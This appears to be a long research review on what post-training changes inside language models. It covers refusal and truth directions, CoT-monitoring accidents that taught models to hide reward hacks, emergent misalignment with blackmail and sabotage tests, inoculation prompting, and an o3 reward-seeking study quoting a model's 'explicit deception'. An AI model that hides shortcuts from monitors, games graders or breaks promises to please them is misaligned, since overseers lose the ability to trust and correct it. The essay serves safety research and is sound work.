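For Llama, Du and colleagues took each of the three models' refusal directions from whichever token position worked best, so the positions differed, whereas they took all the truth directions from the same position. This may explain some of the low similarity. It can't explain all of it, because in Gemma-2-9B both refusal directions came from the last token, and adding the base model's direction still produced only 9% refusals, compared with 75% for the Instruct model's own.

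The result also varies between models. In the much smaller Qwen-1.5-0.5B, removing the base model's direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%, close to the 4% reached by removing the trained model's own direction. The Llama base model already refused 21% of harmful requests, so refusal is not entirely new. Du and colleagues cite work by Kissane and others in which a refusal direction from an Instruct model also worked in its base model. If so, the base model's later layers can already turn that vector into a refusal, and post-training may have added a new way to trigger it.

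Oddly, adding the base model's refusal direction to the SFT model made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, compared with 59% for the base model. Du and colleagues suggest that SFT makes a model prone to refusing and that the Instruct model's preference training reduced this tendency. But their SFT model comes from a separate project with its own training data and is not an earlier stage of the Instruct model. The different training data could equally explain the difference.

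They had less success explaining why post-training changes a model's confidence. They examined "entropy neurons", which make a model's output probabilities more or less spread out without changing which token ranks first. Of the ten they identified in each model, eight to ten were the same before and after post-training, so these neurons don't explain the change.

### When the answer ignores what the model represents

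All six sets of statements in the truth tests were short, unambiguous and affirmative. When Laubrock (2026) added the word "not" in *Represented but misread*, the results changed.

Laubrock measured how well a model's answers separated true statements from false ones with $d'$, a score from signal detection theory. Zero is chance, a negative score means that the answers tend to be the wrong way round, and the maximum on this test was 4.54. Linear probes reached that maximum in all six base models, but the answers often fell far short:

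| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.36 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.77 |

The Apertus base model's general truth direction apparently ignores the word "not". This explains the gap between its probe and its answers better than the idea that it is like model D in the first section, which represents the truth and says the opposite. When Laubrock trained a probe on simple statements and applied it to negated ones, it sorted them the wrong way round in both the Apertus and OLMo 2 base models. In both, the direction seemed to track whether a city and a country belong together. After SFT, the same kind of probe sorted the negated statements correctly. A gap between a probe and an answer is therefore not enough to show that a model is lying. Du and colleagues' stable truth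 direction may also be stable only for plain statements.

Laubrock then used patching to find where the improvement came from, this time copying activations from the SFT model into the base model. At layer 16, copying only the activations at positions after the statement raised $d'$ from −0.87 to 4.15 in Apertus and from 0.63 to 3.26 in OLMo 2. This suggests that fine-tuning changed how the model turns a representation into an answer. But in OLMo 2, the activations of the statement itself accounted for 82% of the improvement at layer 12. Fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated sentence at that layer, which is more than a change of format.

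Post-training can also make answers worse. When Laubrock asked models whether a person or an AI had written a German text, probes distinguished the two kinds of text well, but post-training lowered the $d'$ of the answers by an average of 0.34. The training data may be the reason, since the SFT data for OLMo 2 contained 2,685 requests to judge whether something was true, but a search found none to judge who had written a text.

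To test the influence of the data, Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2 on ordinary conversations plus 2,000 correctly labelled news texts. On new news texts, $d'$ reached 4.28, compared with −0.30 without the added examples. On short chat messages, $d'$ was −0.58 after the same training, because the features that distinguish AI-written news don't distinguish AI-written chat messages in the same way. A small amount of output-level training can thus connect a model's answers to information it already has, but that information may be a feature that only works on text like the training examples.

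### Routing around toxic text

An earlier case shows what can remain when training suppresses a behaviour. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train GPT-2 medium, a small model by 2024 standards, on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. The model's average toxicity score on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

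Part of each layer in such a model is a large set of neurons. Given an activation vector $x$, their combined output is

$$\sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(k_i \cdot x)$$

Neuron $i$ becomes active when $x$ matches its key vector $k_i$, and then adds its value vector $v_i$ to the running total that later layers use. Lee and colleagues found value vectors that made insults and swear words more likely. DPO barely changed these vectors or their keys, and their cosine similarity to the originals stayed above 0.99. But many tiny adjustments in earlier layers added up to an offset that moved $x$ away from the toxic neurons' keys, so those neurons fired less.

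Lee and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty encourages such scattered changes, but they didn't test this. A short training run with small updates might have the same effect.

Lee later helped to correct part of this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), which repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium and three newer models with up to 8 billion weights. Setting only the toxic neurons to their post-training activity reproduced just 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved the output away from toxicity and the others moved it towards toxicity, so their effects largely cancelled and left a net reduction. The finding that DPO barely changed the underlying vectors held up in all four models.

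### What imitation and reinforcement learning preserve

Unlike DPO, which learns from stored answers, reinforcement learning can train a model on its own answers. This might disturb the model's internals less than imitation through SFT does, and Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found some evidence for this in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and tracked its attention heads, the components that move information between token positions. Before training, they identified 297 heads, about half of the total, as the circuit behind the model's answers. After two epochs, 59.0% of these heads were still part of the circuit with SFT, compared with 72.5% with reinforcement learning.

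The reinforcement-learning model kept more of the circuit even though its output probabilities had a larger KL divergence from the original model's. A small KL divergence therefore does not reliably indicate that little has changed inside a model.

The comparison needs repeating before anyone builds on it. It covers one task and one model, which had already been post-trained. Another count in the same paper gives overlaps of 52% and 68%. The paper also describes reinforcement learning as continuing from the SFT model, but both reported trajectories start from the original model. If reinforcement learning did continue from the SFT model, the experiment compares SFT alone with SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

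### Does suppressed behaviour return?

If training leaves the mechanism for a behaviour in place, further training might bring the behaviour back. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, tested this by first training models to misbehave. One version of GPT-OSS-20B learned to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to a wrong answer. After this training, the hint led the model to answer wrongly on 70.3% of the questions it otherwise got right, up from 26.1% before.

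They then suppressed the cheating using SFT, the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO, or their own method, PEARL. PEARL starts some of the practice answers partway through a cheating response and rewards the model for recovering. It draws on earlier evidence that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, which leaves a model with little practice at correcting itself later.

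| How often the hint overturned a right answer | SFT | GRPO | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after suppression | 5.9% | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | 11.1% | 12.4% | 4.1% |
| After 2,000 new examples of cheating | 35.5% | 36.3% | 21.8% |

The last row is weak evidence that the habit of cheating had stayed dormant in the suppressed models. The original model reached 70.3% when it first learned to cheat from a set of 2,000 examples, so the suppressed models relearned less than it had learned. The middle row is stronger evidence because those examples contained no cheating. However, the rates stayed well below the original model's 26.1%, so some of the increase may be a partial return to its ordinary susceptibility to hints.

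The pattern also depends on the model and the behaviour. In Qwen3-4B, unrelated training barely changed the rate after SFT (3.9% to 4.5%), and SFT held up better than PEARL against 2,000 new examples of cheating. He and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. SFT cut these answers from 29.5% to 3.8%, but they rose to 14.8% after another 18,000 examples of insecure code. The rate rose only from 3.2% to 6.3% with GRPO and stayed below 2% with PEARL. Further training on reasoning hardly changed the rate. These tests measure only outputs, so they don't show whether PEARL removed the behaviour's internal basis or suppressed it more thoroughly.

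### Selection or new structure?

Vergara-Browne and colleagues make the superficial alignment hypothesis precise enough to test. They define the complexity of a task $T$ as the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches a target score $\delta$ when it has access to a model's weights $\theta$:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

The hypothesis is then that, given a pretrained model, short programs are enough for many tasks that would be complex without one. The program might contain a prompt, some training examples or a small set of extra weights. This range covers the three usual arguments for the hypothesis, which are that a base model can become a good assistant with about 1,000 examples, with changes to under 1% of its weights, or with a well-designed prompt alone.

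A short program can get a base model much of the way on a task. The base models solved at most 29.6% of a set of school maths problems unaided, and a program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought OLMo3-32B to 72.2%. The last few points can require a far longer program. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, needed about 6 gigabytes to reach its best maths score. After post-training, programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference, although the post-training data had included practice problems for the same test. The hypothesis can therefore hold for modest targets even if critics are right that reaching high ones takes more fine-tuning.

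Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical argument for selection in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*. They conclude that RLHF cannot create new reasoning abilities because it only reweights the base model's answers. But they count a model as capable of any answer to which it gives a probability above zero. A base model gives every text some probability, so by that standard it is already capable of every answer. They also cite more informative experiments by Yue and others, in which the reasoning of models trained with verifiable rewards mostly fell within what the base models could already produce.

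Selection better explains plain factual knowledge, where the locations, the truth direction and the base model's representations all carry over after fine-tuning. It is a weaker explanation for the new representations that base models can't use, OLMo 2's treatment of negation, and refusal in the larger models. This evidence all comes from models with at most 12 billion weights, and most of the evidence about truth comes from one-sentence statements. Steering shows that a direction can change a model's answer, but not that the model normally relies on that direction.

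Even a purely superficial change could greatly affect a model's honesty. For example, a model needs no new knowledge to follow a short instruction to answer every true-or-false question wrongly.

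## Training that changed what models said more than what they did

A change in a model's wording can also hide what the model does. In October 2026 Google described a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning the model wrote before its answers. The model then wrote much less about shortcuts but apparently took more of them. A year earlier, Anthropic researchers used RLHF to correct a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Afterwards the model behaved well in conversation but kept misbehaving as an agent carrying out tasks with software tools.

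### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Researchers call such written reasoning a chain of thought. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring this text for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and answers. Nobody can check ten thousand lines of complex code by hand, but a second language model can flag the sentence in the reasoning that contains a plan to cheat. In 2025 OpenAI found that its reasoning models often wrote out such plans, with thoughts such as "Let's hack". It also warned that strong supervision of the reasoning can teach models to hide their intent and keep misbehaving.

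The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures for one example, Google's accident, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The figures concern reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the reward was meant to measure. During the run, which was not part of any production model, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, while features of solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

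The 61% is a fall in the number of terms, not in the number of hacks that the model discussed openly. A model can use a term several times in one solution or consider a hack without trying it. If there were 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, and hacks increased by the same 26% as the associated features, there would be 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Openly discussed hacks would have fallen by only about 10%, from 89 to 80, and unmentioned ones would have quadrupled.

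The penalty could reach the reasoning because the grader could see it. Some invented numbers show what follows. Passing a set of tests earns 1 point, an honest attempt passes 40% of the time, and a shortcut always passes. The grader deducts 0.8 points whenever it notices a shortcut. It always notices one that the reasoning mentions, but spots only a quarter of them from the code alone. The average rewards are:

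| What the grader reads | Honest attempt | Shortcut, mentioned | Shortcut, not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and reasoning | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Code only | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Code only, but it spots 90% of shortcuts | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

In the first row, silent shortcuts earn the most reward. In the second row, shortcuts are still rewarded, but not mentioning them earns nothing extra. That matches a comparable run in which Google had stopped the grader from seeing the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Honest work earns the most reward only in the third row.

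Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Such a penalty can damage the evidence a developer would use to check whether the penalty had worked.

Hiding a model's reasoning from the grader may not fully protect the reasoning. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes experiments that trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on text puzzles and sometimes penalised particular words in its final output. A model writes its answer after its reasoning, so reasoning that looks clean can make a clean answer more likely. Rewarding the answer then reinforces the reasoning too. Google's comparison run showed little sign of this, at least in how often the model mentioned hacking.

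### Similar accidents elsewhere

OpenAI and Anthropic have both accidentally graded chains of thought during reinforcement learning on models that they released. At OpenAI, the grader involved scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts in the affected training. The company found no substantial loss in a monitor's ability to read the model's intentions. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the reviewer mostly agreed, and judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern about deploying the models.

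The remaining worry is that training may have suppressed rare statements. If a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those, the model could learn to stop mentioning it without any visible change in an overall monitoring score. Only 15 in a million attempts would be of this kind, but the training runs are so large that even this might be enough for the model to learn from. The reviewer put the chance that training had suppressed such statements at perhaps 3%.

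*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview exposed the model's reasoning to the reward. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. One commenter argued that it was harmless because the episodes involved office work, operating a computer and some science problems, where only the result matters. Another replied that a reward model would naturally penalize a stated intention to cheat. One of the post's authors suspects that Claude models do reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, but mainly for other reasons. Neither company's case compares how often models silently misbehaved before and after training, so Google's small run is the clearest evidence of the three.

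### From cheating on code to wider misconduct

The Anthropic experiment, which MacDiarmid and colleagues published in November 2025, began with reinforcement learning on programming tasks that a model could pass by cheating. The researchers made sure the model knew some ways to cheat, and it learned to use them. In tests unrelated to passing programming tasks, it also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users and try to sabotage safety research. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow fault produces much broader misconduct. Earlier work had shown that misbehaviour can survive safety training when researchers plant it deliberately, but nobody had trained this model to misbehave outside the programming tasks.

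In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect with an openly available model, Llama 3.3 70B. They made the tests for 103 programming problems incorrect, so that a correct program would fail. The system prompt hinted at ways around the tests, such as having the program stop before they began, or recognise each test input and return the expected output.

They then scored each model from 0 to 1 on ten measures of misconduct and averaged the results. In one test, the model learned that its company was about to install a system that could detect misaligned AI, and it had information it could use as blackmail to stop the installation. In another, it could get its own trading programme expanded by fabricating a compliance violation by a human colleague. Models that had learned to cheat averaged between 0.25 and 0.36 across five runs. In runs where the model never took up cheating,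 misconduct did not rise in the same way.

### Good conduct in conversation

MacDiarmid and colleagues next gave their misaligned model RLHF safety training on chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that misconduct fell to zero on chat-like tests, but as much as 70% of the earlier misconduct remained on some agentic tests. If the model had misbehaved 30% of the time on one of those tests, for example, it could still misbehave 21% of the time after the training.

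InstructGPT's objective helps explain why training changed what models said more than what they did. It averages the reward over the training prompts, so it doesn't directly constrain the policy on other prompts, where good conduct depends on how the model generalises. In conversation, a model mostly describes what it would do or gives advice. RLHF can reward a good answer to "Would you sabotage a safety project?" without scoring what the model does when it can edit a safety project's code. A developer who tested the model only in chat would have concluded that the training had worked.

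### Permission to cheat

One remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. Jose and Stastny used the system prompt to tell the model that the only goal was to pass the tests and that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The model still learned to cheat, but its misconduct scores were close to those of models that had never learned to.

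According to Dubiński and colleagues, inoculation reduced the wider misconduct by 75–90% in Anthropic's experiment, and the company has since begun using it to train Claude. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that it interrupts a link the model learned in pretraining, where text about cheating tends to include other bad behaviour. If the instructions allow the shortcut, taking it is no longer a sign of bad character. However, Jose and Stastny note that researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

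Preventing the cheating and making the safety training more varied, both more ordinary remedies, each helped in Anthropic's experiment too. Jose and Stastny fixed the loopholes in their programming tasks and confirmed that preventing the cheating helped.

Jose and Stastny also tried giving the permission earlier, in about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to help developers find and repair weaknesses. The model's answers suggested that it had accepted this view. It defended the view in debates and approved of its own cheating more than the original model did. Yet after learning to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misconduct, worse than the models that had not read the documents. They suspect that the documents strengthened the association between cheating and misconduct that they were meant to break.

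The same technique could create a new association. When other documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, a model that then learned to cheat gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. The researchers used one model and far less text than pretraining does, so more text might have overridden the old association. At this scale, the model's stated beliefs about cheating were a misleading guide to how further training would affect it.

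### Was the training just too narrow?

A simpler reading of Anthropic's result is that safety training on conversations fixed behavior only in conversations, and that training on agentic tasks would have fixed behavior there too. More varied safety training helped, which supports this reading.

Dubiński and colleagues examined how much additional good examples can help in supervised fine-tuning. In an earlier experiment, GPT-4o trained on insecure code alone gave misaligned answers to about 20% of general questions, or 65% when the prompts evoked programming. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful chat, then asked eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, with and without an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

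| Training data | Model | Misaligned answers, plain question | Misaligned answers, code format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code first, then 10,000 chat examples | GPT-4o | near zero | 0.41% |

Replacing a tenth of the insecure code with chat almost eliminated the misconduct that a standard test would find, but much remained when the question resembled the bad training data. The last row better supports the idea that the training was too limited, because a large amount of good chat, given afterwards, removed nearly all the misconduct even in the code format.

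Broader training is harder to design when nobody knows which situations it needs to cover. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which the 20% that contained fish were poisonous. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, but none to a user who was bored on a road trip. A developer who did not know about the fish recipes would have had little reason to ask about fishing.

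Inoculation can leave similar triggers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under a system prompt that called for them. When they later asked unrelated questions under the same system prompt, 11.6% of the answers were misaligned if the model had trained on its own wrong answers, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. In a related test with DeepSeek-V3.1, training on another model's answers and the reasoning behind them reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own answers, often with reasoning, which may be why inoculation worked better at Anthropic. In another experiment, even a prompt with the opposite meaning to the inoculation prompt sometimes brought back the unwanted behaviour.

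Inoculation gives the model permission to cheat, which adds no new tasks and leaves the reward unchanged. The model still cheats but behaves better elsewhere, so the narrow range of training tasks cannot explain why inoculation works. What a model learns from an episode evidently depends on the context the developer provides as well as on the range of episodes.

Narrow training does not explain Google's result either. The penalty already covered the tasks on which the model was taking shortcuts, but the model could avoid it more easily by leaving a shortcut out of its reasoning than by giving the shortcut up. Training on more tasks graded in the same way would have given the model more practice at leaving shortcuts out of its reasoning. Anthropic's RLHF had a different problem, because it missed the situations in which the model misbehaved. Varied training can fill that gap if the developer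 knows which situations to include. Fixing the problem with Google's penalty requires a grader that can recognise a shortcut in the work itself, whether or not the reasoning mentions it.

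## OpenAI's o3 and the tendency to follow the grader

Even a grader that recognised every shortcut would not have shown Google why its model worked honestly. The model might solve problems properly because the task calls for it, or because it has inferred what its grader checks. In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published a way to separate these explanations. They tried it on o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025, and found that versions from late in training followed the grader more than earlier ones did.

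### Equal outputs, equal scores

Apart from its pretraining term, InstructGPT's objective depends on the policy only through the probabilities it gives to answers. Two policies with identical probabilities for every answer to every training prompt therefore get the same score, even if their internal computations differ. The same is true of the SFT and DPO losses.

Two real networks would rarely behave identically on the training prompts, but networks that nearly match are almost as hard to tell apart by their rewards. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the networks behave differently on one training prompt in a thousand, their average rewards differ by at most 0.001. On prompts outside the training set, they can behave completely differently without affecting the score.

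This argument is only about the score, which is one part of training. The algorithm starts from particular weights and changes them in small steps, so it may reach one policy and never come near another that would score just as well. In that case, the starting weights and the algorithm determined the outcome, and better feedback of the same kind would not have changed it.

### Reporting knowledge or predicting the labeler

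*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) applies the argument to honesty. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Its owners watch through a camera, but the system's internal model of the vault contains more information than the camera shows. The owners want the system to answer questions like "Is the diamond still there?", so they reward correct answers in cases they can judge.

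Two policies would do well. The "direct translator" finds the answer in what the system represents and puts it into words. The "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the camera would believe and answers with that. The two policies agree as long as the owners' beliefs are correct. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is there.

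Labelers' mistakes favour the human simulator over the direct translator. Suppose a model represents the truth about all 1,000 training questions and the labelers are right about 970 of them. The direct translator agrees with the labelers 970 times and the human simulator 1,000 times. Better labelers could remove this gap, but the direct translator could at best tie with the simulator, because no policy can match the labelers' beliefs more often than one that predicts them perfectly.

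None of this shows which policy a real model learns. To find out, researchers need a situation in which the two policies would lead to different behavior, and the o3 experiment created one.

### Seeking reward without hacking it

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model, a program that runs tests, or a monitor that watches the model in use.

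*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) uses examples to distinguish reward hacking from reward seeking. A boat in a racing game once learned to spin in circles because that earned a high score. It was hacking its reward without any concept of a grader. Conversely, a model might consider rigging a programming test, decide that the grader would probably catch it, and solve the problem properly. That model seeks reward but behaves as its developers intended.

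Meinke, who supervised the o3 study, expects such a model to misbehave once it predicts that the grader is absent or easy to fool. As an example, Meinke cites OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation in July 2026. Meinke argues that training had surely never rewarded the agents for hacking into the platform, and that the behaviour must therefore have come from a general pursuit of high scores.

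### Two copies with opposite beliefs

When developers and graders want the same thing, a reward-seeking model and an aligned one act alike. Højmark and colleagues therefore made models believe that developers and graders want different things. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the two copies then write code differently, the difference shows whose preference the model follows.

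A language model wrote about 4,600 documents for each preference, such as style guides, meeting transcripts and news articles. In one, a screencast presenter claims that solutions using a certain Python construction pass 96% of the grader's quality checks. The documents described what people and graders reward but not how AI models respond, because a model could simply have imitated the responses described.

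Højmark and colleagues had two reasons not to state the grader's preference in the prompt, although doing so would have been much easier. First, the preferences are false and often absurd, so a model that read them in a prompt would probably disbelieve them. For example, OpenAI's leadership has no known policy on loops. Second, a capable model may recognise the prompt as a test. In one transcript, a model's answer looked loyal to users, but its reasoning showed that it sided with them because it thought graders would reward that.

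Telling the model only what the grader likes would not have been enough either. In early trials, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that EU law favours a certain style. The model inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that tries to help users might infer that users like whatever the grader likes. Putting the grader's preferences in direct conflict with the users' preferences rules out that explanation.

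The main tests used three matters of Python style with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. They set four "authorities" against one another in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, fictional EU regulations. If $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often a copy uses style $f$ when it believes that the grader $G$ wants it and the other authority $D$ wants the opposite, the measure is

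$$\Delta_f = \text{logit}\, R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{logit}\, R(G_{\neg f}, D_f), \qquad \text{logit}\, R = \log\frac{R}{1-R}$$

A positive value means that the model follows the grader. On this logarithmic scale, a change of a given number of percentage points counts for more when a habit is already very common or very rare. A rise from 90% to 99% counts for slightly more than a rise from 50% to 90%, because the odds grow elevenfold in the first case and ninefold in the second.

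To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, each to please a different authority. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right authority for all three. On the other three tests, it wrongly showed the user-pleasing version leaning slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, since the original model already leaned towards the grader.

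### What happened during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues started with four checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. The checkpoints came from a run that used reinforcement learning to improve o3's capabilities, with no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of two authorities, a style and a direction of conflict, and tested these copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

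The later checkpoints sided with the grader more, whichever authority it conflicted with. When two other authorities conflicted, such as users and EU law, the gap changed comparatively little. This is evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that later checkpoints just absorb documents better, because better absorption should have widened every gap. The increase was clearest on short Python tasks and on a test involving a broken promise. It was smaller and less certain on a standard set of programming exercises and on tasks that included a moral dilemma, and the researchers don't know why.

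Nobody is harmed by the wrong quotation marks, so they repeated the experiment with honesty. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, on a coding task that it could complete only by using the tool. These are the rates at which the copies broke the promise:

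| Checkpoint | Grader wants the task done, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task done | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On the logarithmic scale, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a regulatory report.

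The documents about finishing tasks did not make the late checkpoint dishonest, since it already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents. The 9% is more striking because the model believed in that condition that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done, and it still usually kept its promise. The other column shows that this honesty had little to do with the promise, but an evaluator who saw only the 9% condition would have described a model that keeps its word even under pressure from its own developer.

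In one transcript, which the researchers picked for its clarity, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs tests, that the tests would fail if it admitted defeat, and that it should therefore make the promise and break it. It called this "explicit deception" and didn't tell the user. This is the first section's model D, which knows its statement is false. Its dishonesty depends on what it thinks the grader will reward.

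### After training on cheating

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, supplied another test. It had trained gpt-oss-120b and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 on programming tasks with RLVR, and both had learned to pass by editing the files that contained the tests. Højmark and colleagues compared these reward hackers with the original models on short Python tasks. The figures show how much more often a model built lists in a single line, instead of with a loop, when it believed that the grader preferred this and another authority did not:

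| Model | Original | Reward hacker |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents didn't mention editing test files, so learning only to edit them would not explain why the model gave more weight to the grader's preferences about loops. Training on cheating evidently taught gpt-oss-120b something broader, much as it led to other misconduct in Anthropic's experiment. The effect in Kimi was far smaller. Redwood independently had the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned reward-seeking faster than Kimi and reasoned about it more openly.

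### How far the result reaches

The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, unlike the model OpenAI released, and their reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities. They therefore provide little direct evidence about RLHF, where a model might learn to anticipate labelers instead of test programs. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to vary with context. A model could be most attentive to approval in the setting where it was trained, such as conversation for a model trained on people's ratings or coding for a model trained on code. They tested only the coding case, mostly on short tasks.

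As a side effect, both sets of documents pushed promise-breaking in the early checkpoint well below its original rate, probably because they made honesty and promises more prominent. Some fine-tuned copies also produced garbled text, which the researchers discarded. They did not broadly compare the copies with the originals on unrelated prompts, so the fine-tuning may have changed other things. Differences between the two sets of documents, such as how believable they are, could favour one authority over another. But those differences would affect all the checkpoints, so the growth of the gap during training is better evidence than its size at any one checkpoint.

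The growth was seen in only one run of one model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), by a researcher who posts as vigji, was the first independent attempt to find it elsewhere. It repeated the experiment on OLMo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. OLMo 3's training may not have produced reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues had warned that this kind of result would be hard to interpret, because they had needed many attempts to find documents that worked, and a model that fails to recall the documents looks the same as one that doesn't care about the grader. Meinke's view that current models are "pretty convergently" reward-seeking goes beyond what these experiments show.

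The method also doesn't show why a model follows the grader. The model might value approval for its own sake, or it might be trying to avoid modification so that it can pursue some other goal later. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives similar to reward-seeking are at least roughly as plausible as reward-seeking itself and carry different risks.

### Why varied training might make it worse

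In the previous section, more varied safety training reduced misconduct. Variety helps if the training includes situations where a bad policy earns a low reward. But a reward-seeking policy that correctly predicts its grader never earns a low reward, so adding situations may not expose it.

More varied training may even favour reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, with the same total computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

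A simplified calculation of my kind of case would run as follows.

 Suppose a habit that works in only one environment starts out 1,000 times as common as reward-seeking, and both earn the same reward. If every training step reinforces a strategy, the whole run multiplies its relative frequency by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Reward-seeking helps everywhere, so it gets the full factor. With $N$ equally common environments, each local habit benefits from only one step in $N$ and grows by $e^{10/N}$. At the end of the run, the ratio of the local habit to reward-seeking is $1000\,e^{10/N - 10}$:

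| Number of environments | More common strategy after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | Local habit, by a factor of 1,000 |
| 2 | Local habit, by a factor of 7 |
| 4 | Reward-seeking, by a factor of 1.8 |
| 10 | Reward-seeking, by a factor of 8 |
| 100 | Reward-seeking, by a factor of 20 |

These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that reward-seeking learned in one environment carries over fully to the others, though real models may transfer it only in part. The calculation also leaves out a third strategy, doing what the task asks. That works across environments too, so variety favours reward-seeking over it only if the graders make mistakes that a reward-seeker can exploit.

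*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, similarly concludes that reward-seeking can begin at a very low probability and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough.

### A model built to hide its aim

If developers can't tell a model's aim from its scores, they need another way to find it. In 2025, Anthropic tested several methods on a model it had built with an aim that only its makers knew. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, first trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 flaws in reward models. According to the documents, for instance, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and lower scores to advice to see a doctor.

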